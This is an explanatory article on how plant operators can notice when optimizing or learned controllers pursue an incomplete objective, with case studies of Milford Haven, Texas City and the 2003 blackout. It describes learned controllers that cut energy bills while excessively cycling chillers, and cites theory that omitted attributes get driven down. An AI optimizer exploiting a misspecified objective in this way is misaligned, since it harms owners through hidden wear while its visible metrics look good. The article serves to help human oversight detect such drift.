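# How human operators notice when an infrastructure optimizer pursues the wrong objective

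## Optimizing controllers and what their operators can see

An optimizing controller is software that chooses control actions to minimize or maximize a stated quantity, such as energy use or cost. Refineries, chemical plants, power grids and the cooling plants of large buildings increasingly run on such software. Operators supervise it from a control room, where they watch the process on screens and can step in. This is already the usual arrangement in refining and chemicals. *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) describes the operator there as supervising the process rather than controlling it directly.

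Engineers call the quantity that the software minimizes or maximizes its objective, and somebody has to write it as a formula. The formula may leave out something the owners care about, or their needs may change without the formula being updated. Either way, the software keeps optimizing the formula, perhaps very competently. This problem is unusual for operators because the equipment is sound and the software works, but the objective is wrong. Their evidence consists of measurements, alarms (signals that an abnormal condition needs a timely response) and the behaviour of the machines.

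### The layers of control

Large plants are controlled in layers, and each layer generally acts more slowly than the one below it. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes four tiers. From the bottom up, they are field devices (sensors, valves and motors), regulatory control, advanced process control and production control.

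Regulatory control consists of single feedback loops, of which a household thermostat is a crude example. A sensor measures one variable, and the controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the target value) and moves one valve to reduce the difference, called the error. Most such controllers are PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controllers, which adjust the valve based on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) reports that more than 95 percent of process control loops use PID. A PID loop has no term for cost and does not directly account for limits such as a maximum reactor temperature. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that engineers can respect such limits only indirectly, by tuning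 the loop well.

Model predictive control, the usual form of advanced process control, handles limits explicitly. At each step, the software uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant would respond to various sequences of moves. It picks the sequence with the best predicted result inside the limits, applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25 °C. The temperature is 22 °C, but forecast sunshine would raise it to 28 °C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling now, although an operator who looks only at the thermometer would see no reason for it.

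Plant-wide economic optimization sits higher still. It works out the most profitable operating point, typically over hours, and passes it down as setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how model predictive control then steers the plant towards those setpoints, while the PID loops carry out the moves within seconds. Many plants lack the upper layers, so people choose the setpoints by hand. Operators see and adjust all this through the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that connects the control room to the equipment. A controller runs in closed loop when its decisions reach the equipment without a person entering them.

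Reinforcement learning is another way to obtain a controller. The software tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns measurements into actions. The reward encodes the objective. This affects supervision because an engineer with access can read the explicit problem that a predictive controller solves at every step, whereas a learned policy typically reflects its objective only through the effects of training.

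Learned controllers can operate at different levels of a control system. *A Practitioner's Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications* judges them unlikely to replace PID or model predictive control, and sees more promise in tuning existing controllers, advising operators during upsets and managing plant-wide disturbances such as weather. Gu (2026) describes a similar tuning role in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where reinforcement learning finds good parameters for an ordinary PID controller. An operator of such a plant would be looking at a familiar PID loop whose settings come from a learned optimizer.

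### Objective and constraints

The optimizing layers differ in how they search, but engineers can write the problem for all of them in roughly one form. In notation close to that of Naagarajan and colleagues, it is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k,d_k)$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,d_k), \qquad g(x_k,u_k,d_k)\le 0.$$

In this notation, $k$ counts time steps and $H$ is the number of steps the controller plans ahead. The state $x_k$ collects the plant's temperatures, pressures and levels at step $k$. The actions $u_k$ are the controller's choices, such as setpoints or the number of machines running. The disturbances $d_k$ are factors outside its control, such as weather, demand and the price of electricity. The process model $f$ predicts the next state. The function $\ell$ gives the cost of one step, and the sum of these costs is the objective. The function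 $g$ expresses the constraints, the limits the controller must respect, so that a value of zero or less is within the limit. For the greenhouse, $g$ would be the temperature minus 25.

*Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller for a plant that uses several chillers (large refrigeration machines) and a storage tank to supply chilled water to a group of buildings. The cost of each step is its length times the electricity price times the total power drawn. The constraints are that the equipment must stay within its limits and the plant must deliver the cooling the buildings need. Every ten minutes the controller sets the number of chillers running and four flow rates, and lower-level loops hold the flows at those rates.

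An objective affects every decision, while a constraint has no effect until the plant comes near the limit. A quantity that appears in neither has no influence, so the optimizer will let it move to any value if that saves even a cent. Designers of learned controllers often turn a constraint into a penalty inside the reward, which blurs the boundary between objective and constraint. Guo and colleagues did this with the cooling demand and had to find the penalty's weight by trial. When the penalty was too small, the controller never learned to meet the demand, and when it was too large, the controller saved no money.

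### Three routes to objective drift

Objective drift is a gradual widening of the gap between what the controller optimizes and what the people responsible want. The cause can be an omission in the objective formula, a change in the world around it, or a change in the controller.

Omission is the easiest to document. In a simulated week, Guo and colleagues' learned controller cut the electricity bill by 16.8 percent compared with a conventional rule-based baseline. It also switched chillers on or off 114 times, against 45 for the baseline. The researchers were not surprised, because they had set no penalty for switching, although fast cycling greatly shortens a chiller's life. Their predictive controller switched them 65 times, but only because they had added a step to reduce switching after a first version cycled at an extreme rate.

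Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) observe in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* that most studies of learned building controllers reward only comfort and energy cost and rarely measure how often the compressor cycles. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) uses a reward based on electricity cost plus a penalty for undelivered cooling, and treats maintenance as a constant that operating decisions cannot affect. By contrast, the reward in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) discourages frequent switching. But adding a term to the reward can create a new loophole. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a system whose designers wanted the chillers to share the work evenly. They saw that a controller could satisfy this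 by turning all the chillers on or off together, so they added a further penalty to prevent it.

None of these simulations shows a gap widening over months in a working plant, and the argument that it would widen is theoretical. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The machine improves its score step by step, and if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and putting the freed resources into an included one. In their worked example, the person gains at first and loses only later, which makes supervision harder. They also prove that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily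 large, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for it indefinitely.

A chiller plant is less extreme than this model. Ahmed and colleagues note that field controllers normally suppress cycling with hand-tuned timers, and these limit the damage. The same tendency still applies wherever the plant can save electricity by shortening machine life. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which the person revises the formula at intervals, but this requires someone to have noticed what the formula lacks.

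The gap can also open without any initial mistake, when a formula that fit at commissioning stops fitting because the plant, the prices or the needs have changed. For example, Ahmed and colleagues price one start of a domestic heat pump at 0.0133 euros by dividing the cost of a replacement compressor, about 2,000 euros, by the roughly 150,000 starts for which manufacturers rate it. If a replacement came to cost 4,000 euros, the price per start should double, and a controller still using the old figure would start the heat pump too often even though its software had not changed. Comfort limits can become outdated in the same way when a building is converted from offices into laboratories.

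Retraining or retuning can also change what a controller does, even if its formula stays the same. The training procedure of Guo and colleagues produced a succession of controllers, and later ones were not reliably better. The fortieth could outperform the fiftieth, so they had to test the candidates in simulation, and they kept the twenty-sixth. A plant that retrains its controller in service without such tests may end up with a different controller from the one its engineers approved.

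In a clearer example, Ahmed and colleagues trained two heat-pump controllers on the same reward, which included a penalty for each compressor start, and changed only the learning algorithm. In the simulated peak heating period, one controller produced no compressor starts and the other produced 4.29 a day, compared with 1.07 for the baseline. The zero slightly understates what a real machine would do, because the study counted a compressor as running even at a thousandth of its capacity, which real compressors cannot sustain, but the difference between the controllers is too large for this to explain. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the reward formula alone, even a good one, how the controller will treat the compressor.

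From the control room, several other faults resemble objective drift, and the symbols help distinguish them. Sensor drift, a gradual change in an instrument's error, corrupts the measured state $x$. An outdated process model is a wrong $f$. When equipment fails, the plant no longer carries out the action $u$ that the controller commands. Objective drift is a problem with $\ell$, a limit missing from $g$, or a policy that no longer does what its designers intended $\ell$ to achieve.

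Each fault that resembles objective drift has its own check. A technician can compare a suspect thermometer with a reference one, and an engineer can compare the model's predictions with what happened. To check equipment, an operator can compare the command with the response. *Fault-Tolerant Temperature Control of HRSG Superheaters* (2025) describes a power plant where the control system had commanded a valve to close, but field measurements showed continued flow, indicating a leak. The steam temperature overshot to nearly 523 °C, close to the boiler's trip point, and the operator had to lower the setpoint by hand. Objective drift can pass all of these checks. The remaining check is to compare the controller's behavior with what people want, which no instrument measures.

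### Masking

Feedback control has a side effect that makes any slow change harder to see. Consider an invented tank whose level a controller holds at 50 percent by moving an inlet valve. Fully open, the valve passes 10 litres a second. Customers draw 4 litres a second, so the valve rests at 40 percent. Now the tank springs a leak of 1 litre a second. The level dips slightly, the controller opens the valve, and because its integral part keeps acting for as long as any error remains, the level returns to 50 percent. The valve settles where inflow equals outflow:

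$$v=\frac{q_{\text{out}}+q_{\text{leak}}}{10},$$

where $v$ is the valve opening as a fraction, and $q_{\text{out}}$ and $q_{\text{leak}}$ are the customers' draw and the leak in litres a second. The valve now stands at 50 percent. At a leak of 3 litres it stands at 70 percent, at 6 litres it is fully open, and all this time the level display reads 50. Only beyond 6 litres does the level start to fall for good, and by then the controller has nothing left to give. The leak was visible from the first day in the position of the valve. It never showed in the level, which is the number most people would watch.

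This is masking, in which a controller hides a developing fault by compensating for it. It also occurs in realistic simulations. In the simulated chemical plant of *OperAItor* (2026), cooling water 3 degrees warmer than usual changed the pressure in a distillation column by at most 0.011 bar, while the cooling valve went from about 60 to 69 percent open. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated reactor in which deposits slowly foul the cooling surfaces and the valve keeps opening to compensate. Once the valve is fully open, cooling alone can no longer hold the temperature.

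Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is too late to control, and concluded that the automation should itself watch for unusual movements. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected the resulting turn until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew small drones with damaged propeller blades. A drone with 10 percent damage tracked its course almost as well as an intact one, but with 15 percent damage it sometimes went out of control.

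Although objective drift is not an equipment fault like these, it leaves traces in similar places. The controller has to keep the variables with limits on the operator's screen within those limits, so they are the least likely to show a change in its objective. The change shows in how often and how hard the controller runs the machines.

### No reasons given

Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands the controls to a human first officer instead of the autopilot. In the case of the failing engine, he suggests, the officer would soon have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". An autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. It physically turns the control wheel, so the crew can see the corrections, but only if they look. On another flight, which had a fuel leak, all three crew members missed the slowly turning wheel until one of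 them happened to spot an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of that incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the accident report.

Like the captain, the operator of an optimizing controller sees only actions and measurements, with no stated reasons to read and nobody to question. The operator cannot verify each action in real time, because the company installed the computer to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. Bainbridge made this argument before any of the present systems existed. The operator can only judge in general whether the actions look acceptable. An unusual action may be a clever response to a forecast, like the early cooling of the greenhouse, so an operator who overrides every puzzling action loses the savings.

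Researchers are trying to supply the missing reasons for controllers' actions. Naagarajan and colleagues generate explanations for predictive controllers, partly by identifying which constraint the plant would have violated without a given move. Experts rated the explanations' accuracy 3.29 out of 5. The method needs access to the optimization problem and has not yet been extended to black-box learned controllers. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) reviews other methods that need only a controller's inputs and outputs. Language models could also help, but *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) finds that their credible uses in building control are bounded tasks, such as explaining control logic or proposing actions for review.

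Even a perfect explanation of this sort might not do much to help an operator notice an omission. If asked why a second chiller started at 14:10, the tool might correctly answer that electricity was about to become more expensive and the storage tank was low. It would not mention wear, because wear played no part in the decision, and the operator would have to notice that wear was missing from a list of good reasons.

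### An invented example: chiller starts

The following case is invented, but each part of it is ordinary. An optimizing controller runs a large building's cooling plant in closed loop. It minimizes energy use while keeping every temperature within set limits, and it takes no account of wear. The controller keeps learning from the plant's own data, and over the months it gets better at saving energy by switching a chiller off, letting the water warm towards the upper limit, then restarting the chiller and running it at its most efficient load.

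The chillers start 4 times a day in the first week and 8 times a day twenty weeks later. Every temperature has stayed within its limits, and energy use has fallen. Suppose that the electricity bill has dropped from 1,000 to 960 euros a day at constant prices, and that each start uses up 15 euros' worth of chiller life.

| | Start | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller starts per day | 4 | 8 |
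| Electricity, euros per day | 1,000 | 960 |
| Wear from starts, euros per day | 60 | 120 |
| Total, euros per day | 1,060 | 1,080 |

The controller's objective has improved by 4 percent, but the owner is 20 euros a day worse off, because each additional start saves 10 euros of electricity and causes 15 euros of machine wear. If the number of daily starts rises steadily, the plant makes 280 more starts over the 20 weeks than it would have at the old rate.

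The change is hard to see from the control room because the daily count of chiller starts rises by only 0.2 a week, far less than it differs between a mild day and a hot one. An operator on an eight-hour shift would see one or two starts at the beginning of the period and two or three at the end. A suspicious operator would probably first blame the weather, then a thermometer, then a chiller cutting out by itself, but would find the thermometers accurate and the chillers responding correctly to every command. A statistical check on the number of starts could detect the trend, if anyone had thought to count them. The figure the plant manager is most likely to see each month is the electricity bill, which keeps falling.

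## The Milford Haven refinery explosion of 1994

The operators of the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales had far more to notice on Sunday 24 July 1994 than the operator of the invented chiller plant, who has almost nothing. During an upset that lasted about five hours, pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet was shut, and alarms sounded every few seconds. The operators still had not found the fault when escaping liquid and vapour exploded at 13.23. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated and published its full report in 1997.

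### From the storm to the explosion

The accident happened in the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter hydrocarbons, mainly for fuel. Its designers had saved energy by using hot oil from one part of the process to heat others. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that this made the controls and their interactions complex.

The two most important vessels in the accident were the debutaniser and the flare drum. The debutaniser is a distillation column that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquid, which leaves through a valve at the bottom. The flare drum is between the unit's relief valves and the flare stack, where the refinery burns waste gas. The drum catches any liquid, because the pipe beyond it was built to carry only gas.

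A thunderstorm crossed the refinery between about 7.20 and 9.00. Lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds, and later power dips repeatedly tripped pumps and coolers. Safety valves on the crude distillation column opened, and lightning ignited the vapour they released. The staff shut that column down because of the fire, and during the morning they shut down all the other process units except the cracking unit.

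The cracking unit briefly lost its feed of oil and regained it between 7.47 and 8.00, which made liquid levels fluctuate. The debutaniser's outlet valve was stuck shut, but the distributed control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the debutaniser but could not leave in the normal way. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line.

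The unrecognised valve problems also helped to shut down the wet gas compressor, which normally sends light gases on for recovery. This sent much more vapour to the flare system, and the operators were soon trying to restart the compressor while liquid collected in the flare drum. The drum's high-level alarm went off at 12.56, but HSE's investigators found no evidence that anyone saw it.

The drum overfilled and pushed liquid into its outlet pipe. The shock broke a corroded elbow, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. About 30 seconds later, a heater roughly 110 metres away ignited the cloud. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries. It was a Sunday and few people were on site, which probably prevented deaths. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took another nine to regain full capacity.

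HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the cracking unit running when it should have been shut down. The staff were trying to hold this complicated unit steady while fighting a fire and handling several shutdowns. Shutting down the cracking unit would have stopped the flow into the debutaniser, even if nobody had worked out what was wrong with it.

### One alarm every two or three seconds

The control system had about 2,040 configured alarms, 87 percent of them high priority. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, adds that many were purely informative. Priority labels help operators choose which alarms to look at first, but only about one alarm in eight had a lower priority.

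For hours after the lightning strike, alarms came at an estimated rate of at least one every two or three seconds. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. If they had divided the work perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act. The count of 275 comes from the only alarm log that survived, so the true number may have been higher. Industry guidance written after the accident recommends fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset.

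The flare drum alarm sounded 27 minutes before the explosion, which might have been long enough for operators to respond. But at the estimated rate of 20 to 30 alarms a minute, another 540 to 810 would have followed it in that time. HSE still uses the accident as its main example of alarm overload, and its *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a "barrage of alarms for five hours".

The refinery had too many alarms because distributed control systems, still fairly new in 1994, made it very easy to add them. In the podcast *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* (Purdum and Kerin, 2024), Kerin, the director of a process-safety centre at the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recalls of that period, "We put alarms on almost everything." Research for HSE in 1998 found the same problems across the industry.

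Fewer alarms would have made the flare drum alarm easier to see, but might not have led anyone to the debutaniser valve. A typical process alarm compares one measurement with one limit, so the drum alarm could show that the drum was too full but not where the liquid was coming from. The stuck valve gave no cause for an alarm because it appeared to be open, as it should have been.

The operator of the leaking tank in Section 1 faced a similar difficulty, but could find the leak by looking at the valve position instead of the level. At Milford Haven the indicated valve position was wrong, so an operator who doubted it needed another measurement to check it against. HSE listed inadequate maintenance of plant and instruments among the failures, and tests after the accident showed that several instruments needed attention.

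According to the Joint Research Centre, a separate controller could automatically shut down equipment in three areas that the company had identified as critical: the main cracking reaction, the wet gas compressor and the machinery that recovers power. The debutaniser and the flare drum were not on that list, so the controller did not protect them. HSE later recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

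### How a mass balance would have exposed the valve

A mass balance compares what enters a piece of equipment with what leaves it. Any difference must be accumulating inside, or escaping by a route that nobody is measuring. For a liquid of roughly constant density, engineers can write it in volumes:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}},$$

where $V$ is the volume of liquid in the vessel, $q_{\text{in}}$ is the total flow in and $q_{\text{out}}$ is the total flow out through every exit.

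Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 cubic metres of liquid enter a column every hour and the same amount normally leaves. The outlet valve then sticks shut while its indicator shows it open. Outflow falls to zero, and after half an hour the measured outflow is 50 cubic metres less than the inflow. The operator can tell from this shortfall that something is wrong without knowing which instrument is faulty. The shortfall remains even if liquid escapes through a relief valve, because the normal outlet meter does not count that flow.

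This check would have cleared up much of the confusion at Milford Haven. It needs only a few flow readings and does not use the valve indicator. Provided that the flow meters worked, it would have shown that liquid was entering the debutaniser and not leaving it. The alarms were mostly triggered by the consequences elsewhere.

The control system at Milford Haven did not calculate a mass balance, and the operators did not know how to calculate one themselves, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The screens also showed the unit in separate sections, with no overview of the whole process. The UK Health and Safety Executive recommended that displays include an overview, with mass balance summaries where appropriate, and that companies train staff to do simple balance checks when flows or levels look wrong.

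CSB brought up Milford Haven because a similar accident had happened at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, eight years after HSE published its recommendations, operators there overfilled a distillation tower during start-up, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Feed had been entering for three hours while no liquid left the unit. The control system showed the flow in and the flow out on different screens and did not calculate the difference.

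Worse, the level gauge at Texas City gave a reassuring reading. It could measure only a short span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower, and it was miscalibrated. About 16 minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet and falling when the liquid was at 158 feet. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the wrong reading made sense to him. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound, which he took as confirmation. Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have shown that the gauge and the alarm were both wrong.

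Software can now do this kind of cross-checking continuously. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) describes data reconciliation, an established technique that uses balance equations to correct measurements that disagree with each other. It also makes the general point that correcting a doubtful measurement requires evidence from outside its own channel.

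*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tests two such rules on recorded attacks against a water-treatment plant. In one attack, someone falsified a tank's level reading so that it fell by 1 millimetre a second. The flow meters showed that the tank was filling, so the mass balance exposed the false reading. The other rule compares a machine's reported state with the flow it should produce:

$$r=F-s\,\bar f,$$

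where $F$ is the measured flow, $s$ is 1 when the machine is reported as on and 0 when it is off, and $\bar f$ is its usual flow. The result $r$ should stay near zero. In the second attack the pump was off but water kept flowing, because a standby pump had taken over, so $r$ was clearly positive. A valve shown as open with no flow through it would make $r$ clearly negative, which is the pattern one would expect from the stuck valve at Milford Haven.

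However, the software applies this second rule only in steady operation and ignores periods when equipment is switching. That is sensible because flows take time to settle, but the cracking unit was unsettled all morning, so the check might not have been running for part of the time when the operators most needed it.

People can also mistake a real balance alarm for a false one. When an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, the control centre had a computerised material balance system for detecting leaks, but staff attributed its alarms to column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms in the pipe and upsets the calculation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the rupture went undiscovered for over 17 hours. The company restarted the line twice in that time,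 and those restarts accounted for 81 percent of the roughly 843,000 gallons released.

A mass balance also has limited precision. If each meter in the invented example can be wrong by 2 percent, the two readings of about 100 cubic metres an hour could differ by 4 cubic metres an hour even when nothing is wrong. Operators would notice a blocked outlet immediately, but they could miss a leak of 1 cubic metre an hour unless they tracked the accumulated difference over a long period.

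Objective drift poses a more basic difficulty because it can leave every physical balance intact. When a controller starts its chillers too often, for example, all the water and energy is still accounted for. The nearest equivalent to a physical balance would be a running total of everything the owner cares about, including wear. But an engineer could not be sure that the total left nothing out, because it has no equivalent of conservation of mass, which guarantees that flows add up.

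### The pump-out change of 1991

The flare drum originally had powerful pumps that automatically moved any collected liquid to slops tanks, which hold oil for reprocessing. In 1991 the plant changed the system to send the liquid back to the cracking unit's recovery section instead, at a much lower rate.

The refinery had good reasons for the change. The HSE report cites efficiency and environmental benefits, and Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, specifies that it was meant to reduce hydrocarbon losses and reprocessing costs. Oil returned directly to the process does not have to go through the slops tanks first.

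The modification cut automatic removal from about 221 cubic metres an hour to between 7 and 9, a reduction of roughly 96 to 97 percent. In the 27 minutes between the drum alarm and the explosion, the original system could have removed about 99 cubic metres at full rate, compared with 3 or 4 for the modified one. For comparison, 20 tonnes of light hydrocarbon would occupy roughly 30 cubic metres if it were all liquid. The original system might have prevented the accident, depending on how fast liquid was entering the drum, and would at least have given the operators more time.

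Investigators found no recorded safety assessment of the change. The usual method for such an assessment is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each flow, level or pressure were higher or lower than intended. A HAZOP team would ordinarily ask what happens if much more liquid than usual enters the drum. Nobody appears to have asked this in a way that led to a correction, and the plant ran with the smaller capacity for three years.

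The low-rate system presumably coped for those three years because a flare drum normally receives little liquid, and the plant got its savings. The missing capacity would matter only in a major upset, so an operator watching the drum on an ordinary day would have had no particular reason to suspect a problem.

### How far the change resembles objective drift

The plant had an optimization system intended to keep operation stable, but HSE's report does not list it as a cause of the accident. The comparison with objective drift therefore concerns the change to the pump-out system and the people who made it.

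In the notation of section 1, the change lowered the cost $\ell$ because the plant lost and reprocessed less oil. It also reduced the drum's ability to handle a large inflow, which should have been a constraint in $g$. Judging by the missing assessment, it seems nobody included that constraint in the decision. An optimizing controller that set the pump-out rate and lacked the same constraint could have made the same choice for the same reason.

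The savings and the harm also came at different times. People could see the savings during normal operation, but the harm came only with an unusual event. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example has the same pattern. This pattern makes performance data a poor guide, so the managers could learn very little from three years of smooth operation about how the drum would behave in a storm.

The likeness is weaker because people made the change in a single step, to physical equipment, and then left it alone. The capacity did not keep shrinking from month to month, as it might have under an optimizer, so a statistical monitor would have found no trend between 1991 and 1994. People could best have caught the problem before the change, or by comparing the drum's new capacity with its original purpose.

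A human decision to modify a plant also gives the organisation an obvious occasion for review. Somebody has to propose a new pipe or pump arrangement, and a rule can require a hazard study before anyone builds it. Marsh lists inadequate management of change, the formal procedure for such reviews, among the accident's root causes. An optimizing controller can change how it runs the equipment without anybody submitting a proposal. A company could review each retraining as a modification, but it would still need a way to notice when a policy keeps adjusting itself or a fixed formula no longer suits the plant.

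Texas City is a more gradual human example. The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups of the same unit between April 2000 and March 2005, including the fatal one. The procedure told operators to fill the tower to the middle of the level gauge's range, but in most start-ups they filled it above the range. They deliberately ran the tower high because they knew that losing the liquid level could damage the furnace, and were much less aware of the danger of too much liquid.

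The alarm history shows this preference. Across the 19 start-ups, the tower's level exceeded the high alarm limit 65 times, for more than 50 hours, and fell below the low limit nine times, for just over five hours. Only one start-up kept both the level within the gauge's range and the tower's pressure within the alarm limits. In effect, the operators were minimizing the risk of a low level and leaving out the risk of a high one. Each start-up that ended without an explosion would have made the practice seem safer.

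Here the plant's computer had held the evidence for years, and an engineer could have found it by comparing one start-up with the next, without relying on an operator to spot one alarm among hundreds. Managers had access to the records, but engineers and supervisors told the investigators they were unaware of the deviations. The company had not investigated any of the 18 earlier start-ups.

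## The silent alarm failure before the blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working without the operators noticing. They received no alarms, whereas the operators at Milford Haven nine years earlier had received more than they could read. FirstEnergy's operators believed that their grid was healthy while three of its main lines touched trees and disconnected. The blackout that followed affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and parts of the US had no power for four days.

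The U.S. and Canadian governments investigated the blackout together. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, supplied much of the analysis. Its *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) adds detail on the computers and telephone calls.

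### How the alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's operators watched the grid through an energy management system, which collected readings from substations and power plants. It did roughly the same job as a refinery's distributed control system. One of its programs, the alarm processor, sounded an alarm and logged it when a reading went beyond its limits or a switch changed position.

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm processor then stalled while handling an event, and new data piled up in its buffers until they overflowed. FirstEnergy had nothing in place to check that the processor was working, so nobody learned of the stall.

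The trouble spread to other parts of the system. Between 14:20 and 14:25 some remote terminals in substations stopped working, probably because data had backed up there too. At 14:41 the server running the alarm processor failed. A standby server automatically took over its programs, including the stalled alarm processor, and failed 13 minutes later.

These failures triggered automatic pages to the computer support staff, who did not tell the control room. At 15:08 the staff finished restarting the main server. Its start-up checks showed every expected program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm processor was still frozen, which they could have discovered by asking the operators whether alarms were arriving.

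The rest of the system mostly kept collecting valid readings and passed them to neighbouring companies as usual. Operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the displays by hand. This would have been slow, especially while both servers were down, when a screen that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take 59 seconds, but NERC concluded that they could have found the first lost line shortly after it failed.

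### From the first lost line to the collapse

When a high-voltage line short-circuits, protective relays disconnect it, or "trip" it. The equipment often reconnects the line automatically, but if the fault persists the line stays out of service and its power shifts to other lines.

FirstEnergy lost three lines that helped supply the Cleveland and Akron area: Chamberlin-Harding at 15:05, Hanna-Juniper at 15:32 and Star-South Canton at 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and Chamberlin-Harding was at only 44 percent. They failed because the company had let trees grow too tall beneath them. Star-South Canton had already touched a tree at 14:27, but that time it reconnected.

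Grid operators are supposed to keep enough margin to survive the loss of any one line or generator. FirstEnergy's grid had this margin until a line failed at 15:05. Operators normally have 30 minutes to restore the margin, but the next line failed 27 minutes later. Starting at 15:39, sixteen lower-voltage lines failed as well.

At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. Within about six minutes the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands. People had no real chance of stopping this last stage by hand, as in the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in April 2025.

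The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout. However, NERC found that FirstEnergy had given its operators no way to disconnect that much demand within minutes, so noticing the problem at the last moment would not have been enough.

### Warnings from outside the control room

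No operator can watch every reading on a large grid, so FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to point out the few that mattered. When none came, they assumed their lines were in service. Many control rooms have a large wall map that shows which lines are out, but FirstEnergy's did not have one.

They did have the telephone. The main warnings and other clues, pieced together by the investigators from recordings and interviews, were these:

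| Time | What reached FirstEnergy's staff | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:19–14:36 | Callers report dead remote terminals, and scheduling staff notice that totals are not updating | Nobody connects this with the alarms |
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, asks about the brief Star-South Canton trip | They have seen nothing at their end. They discuss it again at 14:51 and let it drop |
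| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation of the trip from its substation | They have had no alarms, so they see no problem |
| About 15:35 | Two power plants report voltage spikes, and another FirstEnergy control centre asks about activated fault recorders | Something is wrong, but probably on local distribution lines or "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:36 | The regional coordinator warns of an overload if Hanna-Juniper fails, unaware that it failed four minutes earlier | FirstEnergy later said that this call led it to the Chamberlin-Harding failure, but investigators found no record of that |
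| 15:42 | The Perry nuclear plant calls again and doubts that it can keep running | Staff are starting to suspect their computers |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew reports a line hitting a tree, but names the wrong line | The named line still shows power flowing, which adds to the confusion |
| 15:45 | AEP reports that Star-South Canton is out | An operator checks the circuit breakers at FirstEnergy's end and finds them open |

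Several of these calls came from unconnected people, which should have made them more persuasive together. But the operators checked the reports against the absence of alarms, and every check relied on the same failed program. The operators also rarely shared what they had heard. Some sat across the hall from each other, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they had no systematic briefing for the shift change.

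FirstEnergy's confidence may have misled its neighbour, AEP. A minute after the 15:19 call, AEP dismissed its own correct record of the trip as a "fluke".

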